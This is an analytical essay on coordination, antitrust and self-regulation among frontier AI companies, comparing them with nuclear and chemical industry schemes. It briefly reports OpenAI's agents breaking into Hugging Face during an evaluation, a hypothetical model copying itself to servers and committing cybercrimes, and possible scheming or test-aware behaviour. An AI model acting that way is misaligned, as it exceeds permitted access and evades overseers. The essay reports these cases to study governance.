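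Others think existing law leaves the companies enough room to work together on safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have several ways to do so, with different degrees of protection and oversight. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for standards that reduced competition. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with the problem under current law.

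Federal guidance would be easier to correct than a statute if it turned out badly. But as Just Security points out, it would not bind private plaintiffs or override state law. The people who sued in September were subscribers, so guidance would give limited reassurance to a company worried mainly about private lawsuits.

Altman and Amodei were mostly talking about different things when they appeared to disagree about the antitrust exemption. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" so that companies could discuss common standards and pace. Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" before starting to provide confidence that AI is safe. Altman is right about outside evaluators, because each company can bring them in without asking a rival. An agreed limit on pace, however, only works if rivals make commitments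 to one another.

Lehane went further than Altman and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety, comparing them to airlines. Airlines share safety information while competing for passengers, but they don't have to negotiate a joint grounding when a type of aircraft looks dangerous, because a regulator can ground it for every airline at once. No regulator has that power over AI companies' models.

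Officials and politicians have been unsympathetic to a broad antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about one that would allow a coordinated slowdown ("moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has supported strict rules for AI companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

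The two requests are more compatible than Ferguson suggests. A company might want a law that binds everyone and, until Congress passes one, permission to cooperate with whoever is willing. His suspicion is still reasonable, because that permission would let the companies write the rules themselves, and they might set requirements that smaller competitors could not meet.

An American exemption would not protect these companies from European competition law, which also applies to them because they sell there. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's top competition enforcer sees rivalry as a protection against dangerous AI.

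### How much missing cooperation does the law explain?

Distillation is the clearest case. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all lose when a Chinese company trains a cheaper model on their outputs, so they have a commercial reason to cooperate. A distillation campaign may use accounts at several companies, and each company sees only its own part. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Meserole's organisation would benefit from an antitrust exemption, but rivalry alone is a poor explanation for companies failing to defend themselves against a common opponent.

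If Anthropic gives a powerful new model only to trusted partners, Chinese developers have a harder time copying it, but they can still copy a similar model if OpenAI sells one to everyone. The companies would have to restrict access together, which is the kind of agreement their lawyers fear most. Meserole estimated that this kind of copying, known as distillation, had helped cut the American lead from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, so the consequences of not cooperating could be large.

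Competition law explains much less about why companies don't do more mutual testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. Testing unreleased models would be more sensitive because it could reveal what a rival is about to launch, but using an outside evaluator could reduce that problem. Companies would still have to trust the evaluator with their secrets, and a bad result could embarrass them or delay a product. An antitrust exemption would not remove these commercial worries.

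Competition law is part of the reason no joint slowdown exists, because it gives willing companies a good reason not to sign a detailed agreement. But a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's article on the EU antitrust chief. That suggests the companies had not yet given enforcers a precise plan. Before September 2026, most of the companies had not said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Zuckerberg and Huang still reject a collective slowdown for reasons unrelated to antitrust law.

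An exemption from competition law would help most if Altman, Amodei and Hassabis mean what they have said about pacing. Courts don't enforce illegal agreements, so at present a company that kept to a joint pause probably couldn't sue one that broke it. If the law allowed the agreement, the companies could sign a contract with penalties, which would make a rival's promise easier to believe even for a company that distrusted the rival's chief executive. A law that set the pace for every company would provide similar assurance without an agreement between competitors, and it would also bind Meta.

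## Does competition produce better safety methods?

Competition has led AI companies to try a wider range of safety methods than a single company probably would have, but they have been slow to adopt their rivals' best methods. Variety makes AI safer when somebody can tell which methods work and other companies then use them. However, competition often discourages companies from sharing their results.

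### Why try several methods at once?

In the 1950s the economist Richard Nelson studied when the US Air Force should pay for several competing projects instead of choosing one at the start. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he explained that the case for parallel projects is clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. RAND's summary of the paper adds that early work has to reduce the uncertainty substantially. Nelson published a fuller version of the argument in 1961, and Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) similarly describes parallel projects as a hedge.

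AI safety meets most of these conditions. Nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, and the candidate methods differ a lot, from training a model on human judgements to inspecting its internal workings or limiting what it can reach. Trying a method on a small model also costs little compared with training a frontier one. The condition about early learning is harder to meet, because a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

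Suppose four companies each develop a different method, and each method has a 30% chance of working. The chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one works is 76%. But suppose each company relies on its own method, and a failure at any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Then all four have to work, and the chance of that is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.

| Arrangement | Chance that every company has a working method |
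|---|---|
| Four independent methods, and everyone adopts one that works | 76% |
| Four methods that share a doubtful assumption, and everyone adopts one that works | 49% |
| Four independent methods, but nobody can tell which work, so everyone adopts one at random | 30% |
| Everyone uses the same method from the start | 30% |
| Four independent methods, and each company keeps its own | 0.8% |

In this example, the outcome is much worse when companies keep different methods secret than when they all use the same one. This result assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each failure does only limited harm, different methods have an advantage even when kept secret, because all four fail together only 24% of the time, while a single common method fails 70% of the time.

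The second row of the table assumes that all four methods depend on the same idea, which has a 50% chance of being right, and that each method has a 60% chance of working if it is. Each method still has a 30% chance overall, but the companies are much more likely to all fail. Real companies' methods probably share assumptions in a similar way. Several reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) doubted the methods that now dominate the field, such as interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) and monitoring a model's written reasoning. One objected that "detection is not prevention". If written reasoning turns out to be a poor guide to models' goals, several companies will have relied on the same mistaken assumption.

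### How much duplicated work is worthwhile?

Some duplication is worthwhile even though it wastes chips and researchers' time. Suppose a working method is worth 100 and each attempt uses resources worth 10. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the first adds 30 to the expected benefit, the second 21, the third 14.7, the fourth 10.3 and the fifth 7.2, so only the first four are worth making. Within limits, a harder problem justifies more attempts. If each attempt had a 70% chance of success, the third would add only 6.3, so only two would be worth making.

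Competition may attract far more companies than is sensible. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is justified because it raises the chance of success, but competition can produce too much of it. In the example above, if the companies whose methods work split the 100 equally, a fifth company can expect to earn 16.6 but adds only 7.2 to the total, so most of its earnings come at the other companies' expense. Companies keep profiting from joining until there are nine of them, and the net benefit falls from 36 to 6.

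That reasonably describes research into better products, but the benefits of safety research often spread to rivals who did not pay for it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects competing AI companies to do too little exploratory safety research for this reason. The costs also come early and do not depend much on how many customers a company has. If a technique costs $100 million to develop, a single company with 100 million customers spends $1 per customer, while four companies that split those customers equally and develop the technique separately each spend $4 per customer.

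Trout recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, partly because a single insurer could pay for research that helps every company it covers. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the recommendation, but the argument about shared benefits does not depend on that interest. Competition could easily produce too many similar coding assistants and too few attempts to control highly capable AI.

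### What have companies learned from one another?

The best technical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaces some human ratings with a model's judgements, based on written principles. OpenAI later developed deliberative alignment, which trains reasoning models to consult written safety rules before they answer. Trout cites both later methods as refinements of the original technique, which is still central to frontier models.

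This is progress across company lines, though it does not prove that OpenAI took its idea from Anthropic. The knowledge also spread in ways other than competition. The 2017 work was public, and Amodei co-wrote it while at OpenAI, so Anthropic's founders already knew the method well.

Safety frameworks have a better-documented history. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also released detailed policies by May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to evaluate their models for severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined later. The 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published a framework by that December. Six that had made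 the Seoul promise had published none, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Supporters of competition call this kind of copying a "race to the top". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company that adopts a demanding rule gives its rivals an example to follow and makes it harder for them to call the rule impractical. The timing fits OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which followed Anthropic within eight months. This explanation is less convincing for the other nine companies, most of which published after governments had obtained a promise from the industry in Seoul to do so. Since then, California's SB 53 has made frameworks compulsory for large developers. The original idea also came from a non-profit that sells no models.

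Companies copied some parts of the frameworks more readily than others. Of the twelve, the number that included each commitment was:

| Commitment | Companies |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when releasing a model | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
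| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The commitments at the top of the table are mostly less demanding or vaguer than those at the bottom. Any company can promise oversight without saying who will do it, while a promise to halt development could require it to give up a model.

They also changed the list of dangers and how to assess them. Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's did not. xAI relied heavily on numerical test scores. Cohere wrote mostly about everyday problems such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Meta covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons in 2025, but by mid-2026 it had added provisions on losing control of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta may have been following its rivals or responding to SB 53, which also covers loss of control.

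Weaker promises spread too. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all added clauses that tied their safeguards to what competitors did. Anthropic has also begun revising its framework more often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions from the framework's first 20 months and four more between February and May 2026. The February version dropped the promise to stop unilaterally.

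The Future of Life Institute found that, by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One of its reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". That puts too much blame on Anthropic, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their commitments a year earlier. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

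### How far apart are the companies now?

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

These scores quantify the parallel-research argument. The companies' written commitments score 54% when combined, but the typical company scores only a third of that. Even Anthropic could gain 20 points by copying others. The gap is largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the combined score is 75% and the median is 20%. Other industries solved many of those problems decades ago, so an AI company could copy their solutions without new research. Copying would help less with risk analysis,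 where the combined score is only 39%, because some of the methods companies need may not exist yet.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a more precise promise isn't necessarily better kept. Companies also have a legal reason not to copy a rival's strictest commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a more precise promise brings more legal risk.

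The Future of Life Institute tried to assess what AI companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available by June 3, 2026. The overall score is out of 4.3, and "existential safety" means preparing to control systems that match or exceed human ability.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
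| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The better companies have different strengths, each of which could be useful to the others. Reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of dangers, and one praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research without help. Google DeepMind was good at watermarking, which makes AI-generated material easier to identify, and Meta paid outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

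None of them had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Competition had not given any of them enough reason to go first.

xAI is the best example of a company adopting the form of a safety practice without much of the substance. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors, but in July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI does have a framework. The index's reviewers found that it gave nobody clear authority to act when a model crossed a threshold, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

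The grades are rough. The index relies mainly on public information, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Each reviewer also decided how to weigh the evidence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, which measures a policy opinion more than a safety practice. The evidence also predates the Hugging Face break-in and the changes OpenAI made afterwards.

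### Can anyone compare the results?

Companies can learn from each other's experiments only if the results mean the same thing, and their definitions of danger often differ. METR quotes the thresholds that companies used for biological weapons in late 2025:

| Company | The model is dangerous if it … |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | gives novices meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
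| Anthropic | significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a weapon |
| Google DeepMind | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with having no generative AI |
| Meta | would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack |

If a rival has already released a model that helps novices make a known weapon, OpenAI and Meta could run the same test on equally capable new models, get the same score and report opposite conclusions. Under OpenAI's definition, its model would be dangerous because novices had no such help in 2021. Under Meta's definition, the company could argue that its model enables nothing unique.

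Different definitions can still be useful while nobody knows which is best. But a company that wants to look safe can choose the one that suits its model, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether its method is better or its threshold is just higher. Common tests would help, even if companies kept their own safeguards. For example, companies could try different ways of preventing a model from helping with weapons, and a shared test could show which worked.

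### Which accidents does competition prevent?

Customers reward some kinds of safety. A company that stops its models from inventing facts can sell them to banks that do not yet trust them with important work. Trout argues that competition should therefore lead companies to invest considerably in preventing frequent accidents that harm customers. Huang similarly says that market forces are enough.

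The argument that competition improves safety works only if customers can tell which products are safer. In the United States, car insurers fund an institute that publishes crash ratings, so buyers can compare vehicles. Public tests similarly show how often AI models invent facts. No equally clear rating exists for the chance that a model will escape during testing.

Competition is also a weak protection against rare accidents whose victims are not customers. Trout's example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone catches it. He published it less than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, although that incident did much less damage. Preventing such an accident does not obviously make the product work better in the short term. A start-up that needs to impress investors this year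 may reasonably fear falling behind more than a disaster that will probably never happen.

Trout's evidence for this neglect is suggestive. Companies reportedly rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after a release, and OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% also wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question included biased AI as an example of a safety problem, that share hardly changed, but fewer people answered "much more". Trout infers that the experts were mainly worried about catastrophes, but the wording of one question is weak evidence for that.

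The safety index fits the argument better, since its best grade for existential safety was D+, compared with B- for preventing current harms. Future dangers are harder to prevent, though, so the leaders might have done badly on them even without rivals. A monopoly with impatient investors could neglect them too. The evidence supports the narrower claim that competition does not correct the neglect of rare catastrophes the way it helps correct unreliable products.

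### Should rivals test each other's models?

Musk's proposal to let competitors test new models before release would give companies a commercial reason to look for dangers that customers cannot see. He made the proposal in a July 2026 interview, where he also suggested that leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. The government would act only if a company ignored a problem (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Musk wanted the system to start immediately.

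Rival companies have the skills to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic found real faults when they tested each other's released models in 2025. Il Foglio (2026) objected that the plan leaves the first inspection to competitors, but accepted that officials without technical expertise could not assess such fast-changing systems alone. According to Il Foglio, the government would step in if several companies judged a model dangerous and its maker refused to fix it.

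Requiring several companies to agree before delaying a release protects against sabotage, but it also lets more dangerous models through. Suppose three rivals test each model. Each rival independently has a 50% chance of noticing a real danger and a 20% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model. If one complaint is enough to delay a release, they catch 88% of dangerous models but also delay 49% of safe ones. If two complaints are needed, they delay only 10% of safe models but catch just 50% of dangerous ones.

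A better rule would be to accept a single complaint if the maker or an outside evaluator can reproduce the fault. A rival could not easily fake a jailbreak that works for others. The rule would help less with dangers that nobody can demonstrate, such as the possibility that a model will behave differently outside the test. Rivals might also become too lenient, since each would soon need the others to approve its next model.

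The testing would take considerable work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models in the month before Musk's interview appeared. At that pace, each company would have to test three competitors' models every month, for a week or two each. The companies would also have to reveal unannounced products to one another. Even members of the Frontier Model Forum do not show one another unreleased models. Musk acknowledged that he and Altman would have to put their quarrel aside, and said, "if we have to talk, we'll talk".

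Inspection by peers has worked in at least one dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one company's accident could ruin them all. They set up an institute that inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice, and Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But the operators were not racing each other to release better reactors, and federal regulators could revoke the licence of an operator that ignored its peers, while AI companies need no such licence to release a model.

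## Would a united industry make better rules?

Unity alone probably would not give the AI industry better rules. The companies could adopt a common rule faster, and each would find it easier to follow if its rivals did too. But no company would then have much reason to point out that the rule was weak, or that it mainly kept competitors out. The nuclear industry regulated itself fairly well after 1979, but it had inspectors at every plant, backed by a federal regulator.

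### How safety rules could protect large companies

The simplest regulatory capture argument is about fixed costs. If testing and audits cost every company $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. The large company might support the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety, because it would cost the company little and drive out some of its competitors.

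Open-weight developers can't monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model after releasing it, so money would not help them comply with a rule that requires either.

Trump's adviser David Sacks responded to Amodei's September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks accused them of wanting the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to create an approval process that would replace product liability. He also questioned whether METR was independent.

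The advice is a little odd, since courts are especially suspicious when two rivals agree not to make a product. It makes more sense if Sacks meant that each company should stop independently. Governments can also combine liability with other rules. The EU has the AI Act, and from December 9, 2026, it will also apply strict liability to standalone software, so victims will not have to prove the maker was careless.

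Aidan Gomez of Cohere cares more about who writes the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails and warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. But he doesn't think a few dominant companies should decide both the safety standards and the speed of progress. He gives two precedents:

- In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three credit rating firms official status, without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Companies that issued bonds paid the same firms to rate them. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.
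- In 1985 European car makers obtained an exemption from competition law. They had argued that cars were so complex and important to safety that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

The rating firms are the closer parallel, because AI companies also plan to accredit the auditors who will check them. But admitting more rating firms might not have prevented the bad ratings, because a bank with ten to choose from could have gone to the most lenient. The auditors' independence depends at least as much on who chooses and pays them as on how many there are.

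Gomez also has a commercial interest in the argument. Cohere sells AI to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues compared. Cohere might have to change more than Anthropic to meet a demanding common standard.

In June, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said the public would not accept only a few companies controlling how AI learned, where people used it and who gained from it, according to IANS's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns against AI concentration* (2026). He wanted cheaper models and more control for users. Microsoft was then deciding whether to host DeepSeek's models, so it stood to gain from a market with many suppliers. Mustafa Suleyman, Nadella's head of AI, was more in favour of coordination among the leading laboratories. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that this would mean telling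 third parties how capable their models were. The two positions are compatible if the leading companies disclose this information and a wider group decides what to do about it.

People who want more regulation also distrust the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao, who called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, still suggest a way to organise safety talks until the government takes the lead. Noah and Sacks are both suspicious of the large companies, but Noah wants the government to do more and Sacks wants it to do less.

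### Can a rule avoid these problems?

A narrow threshold deals with most of the cost problem. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up in the example would pay nothing. The threshold doesn't help a large company that releases open weights, and it can exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Legislators can reduce the open-weights problem by requiring tests before release, which any developer can do, and by not assuming that every developer can recall a model afterwards.

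The planned Standards Authority would develop the criteria for which models need evaluation, and in doing so would also decide who gets a say. Meta and most open-weight developers will probably fall outside the first round, but they may later have to follow rules they did not help write. 李 reports that this makes some people fear the authority will become a barrier to entry.

Outside members could make this less likely. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, is under consideration to lead the authority, along with Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation, are possible scientific advisers. Barnes knows as much as anyone about testing frontier models, but she could have a conflict of interest in advising a body that accredits evaluators like METR.

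Outsiders also need some power that the companies can't take away. The chemical industry's trade association had a Public Advisory Panel, which it abolished in 2000. Someone who served on the panel for seven years concluded in *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation could achieve part of what government regulation does, but not nearly enough.

Government oversight gives the final decision to people who do not sell AI. It has wide support abroad. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on September 22. Companies can lobby a regulator too, and officials may have their own reasons for punishing a company, as Anthropic found at the Pentagon. But unlike a private body, which can change its standards in a meeting, a regulator usually has to publish its rules and defend them in court.

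Regulation can also open a market rather than entrench its leaders. *An Antimonopoly Approach* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that AI is already highly concentrated and that the right rules could help companies that build products on top of the largest models. Those are competition rules, though, and a safety law might not include them. The argument also doesn't answer Gomez's complaint about safety standards that the leaders write.

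### What happens when businesses agree?

In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark Smith analysed American lawmaking since the Second World War and found that a united business community loses unless the public is on its side. The issues that unite businesses, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media attention. Voters then learn enough to hold their representatives to account, and legislators pay more attention to public opinion.

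This makes a united industry less frightening, at least in a public fight. The ten-year ban on state AI laws lost heavily in the Senate despite support from Google and Meta, but Anthropic opposed it, so the vote was not a test of a united industry. Smith also studied business as a whole, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could agree on everything and still face opposition from chip makers, investors and start-ups.

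Smith's mechanism would work less well for a private standards body. Newspapers cover a Senate vote on banning state laws, but few voters will read about how an auditor gets accredited or which test a model must pass. A united industry could therefore lose the public argument about whether to regulate AI and still get most of the detailed rules it wants. Smith also found that companies have the most influence when they work with organisations such as think tanks to change what Americans believe the government should do. If so, the money AI companies and their executives give to advocacy groups may matter more than their lobbyists.

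Scholars disagree about how much power business has. An essay in The Public Interest describes two schools. Pluralists treat business as one interest group among many, whose power depends on public opinion, the economy and the skill of its opponents. Others think business has a privileged position because it can define the terms of debate and reach officials more easily. If the second school is right, even a divided industry can limit the options legislators consider. Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about how fast to build more capable AI, but both intend to build it, so a legislator who hears only from them will not hear the case for stopping.

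A split can still give legislators useful information. Suppose a bill requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and every company says this is impossible. Legislators can't easily tell whether the companies are right. If one company says it already reports that quickly, the others have to explain why they can't. That company may support the rule because it would cost only its rivals money. Its testimony is more convincing when the rule would also hurt it, as Amodei's proposal to let the government block releases would hurt Anthropic.

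A company that supports a bill its rivals oppose also gives the bill's author an ally, though it may ask for amendments in return, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. The ally is most valuable when legislators need only one frontier company to show that a rule is workable. If they wait for all the companies to agree, a split produces deadlock. If each of five companies independently has a 70% chance of supporting a proposal, the chance that at least one supports it is 99.8%, but the chance that all five do is only 17%.

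The White House came close to the second approach in September, when it asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards before it acted further. Deadlock is also likely when each side prefers the present law to the other side's bill. The damage then depends on what the present law is. Deadlock over federal pre-emption left SB 53 in force, but no equivalent federal law was in place when the plan for a standards body stalled.

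### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Two older industries show what can happen after companies agree to regulate themselves. In nuclear power, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) runs the peer inspections that began after the Three Mile Island accident. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says operators set up INPO on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter. But Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* notes that INPO existed before the panel published its final report, so the companies did not simply wait for instructions.

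INPO sends inspectors to each plant, some of them experienced people from other operators. The companies help write the standards, but INPO decides what they are. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives reviewed the arrangement and gave INPO more authority.

INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes it easier for a plant's staff to admit mistakes. If a company does not fix a problem, INPO takes the matter to the company's board and can press for new managers or even a shutdown. A bad rating also affects what the company pays for insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, says in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the industry gave INPO "ample authority" to put pressure on individual members.

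The pressure works partly because of the NRC. INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then do its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Operators also have a financial reason to care about the safety of one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear accident liability, they must all contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. If $5 billion were split equally across 100 reactors, operators would owe $50 million for each one, including those with perfect safety records. Jack Devanney, a writer on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise they were insuring each other. He adds that it would be nearly impossible to get insurance for a plant outside INPO.

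Devanney gives INPO much more credit than he gives the NRC, whose inspectors he considers inept. But stricter government rules followed the accident too, so INPO can't take credit for every later improvement. After the 2010 oil spill, a presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. The commission's report, *Safety is not proprietary*, called for more effective government oversight as well as a different safety culture in the industry.

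### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

American chemical companies also regulated themselves after a disaster, but with much weaker rules. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could not repair its reputation alone. According to Nash, trade associations impose environmental codes mainly in industries that the public and government think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

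The Chemical Manufacturers Association started its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, describes how it worked. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, and all had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise, but not the results they had to achieve. For instance, a member had to keep reducing waste but chose its own target, and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

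Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside had to check. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox tested two theories about such programmes. Optimists thought informal pressure could work without penalties. Executives whose companies lagged behind would be embarrassed at meetings, and members would absorb new values and learn better methods from one another. Pessimists expected dirty companies to join to look clean, and members to adopt the codes on paper while avoiding the expensive work. Membership could even make it harder for outsiders to tell a careful company from a careless one.

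The results supported the pessimists. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Companies with harder problems may have been more likely to join, so this doesn't prove that joining made a company dirtier. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

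The industry later replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He thinks successful programmes usually face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, have impartial checks on compliance, and give members a forum to negotiate new rules.

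### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

The nuclear and chemical schemes differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. They still give a useful list of things to look for:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Present: INPO staff and people from other plants | Absent: companies assessed themselves | Partly present: Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and six companies have promised outside audits |
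| Sanctions | Present: pressure on boards and higher insurance costs | Almost absent: expulsion was possible but never used | Unknown: the Standards Authority's founders had announced none by late September |
| A regulator behind the scheme | Present: the NRC can shut a plant | Absent for the codes themselves | Mostly absent: California can fine a company, but no US agency licenses models |
| Shared liability for one firm's accident | Present | Absent, though companies shared a bad reputation | Absent, though companies partly share a reputation |
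| A forum for new rules | Present | Present | Present: the White House accord commits companies to regular meetings |

Frontier AI has one advantage over the chemical industry because fewer companies have to agree. In a small group, one or two members may care enough about the industry's reputation to contribute more than their share. Anthropic's decision to bring in evaluators before its rivals did could be an example. But a small group can also leave out the companies most likely to cause trouble, and foreign developers may have no reason to join.

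Like Responsible Care, the White House accord lists controls but doesn't set a required level of safety for models. Its outside auditor makes it stronger than the chemical codes were. Whether the auditor can stop companies from using the accord to hide poor safety practices depends on what happens after a bad report. Confidential reports can work, as INPO's do, if the inspector can take a serious problem to someone with the power to act. An AI evaluator could tell the government or the press, but AI has no regulator equivalent to the NRC.

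King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a shared rule. The Standards Authority could face the same problem if it tried to exclude a developer from the market, and so far it has neither a law nor an antitrust exemption to rely on. It could withdraw a developer's certificate without either, but this would hurt the developer only if customers or insurers required one.

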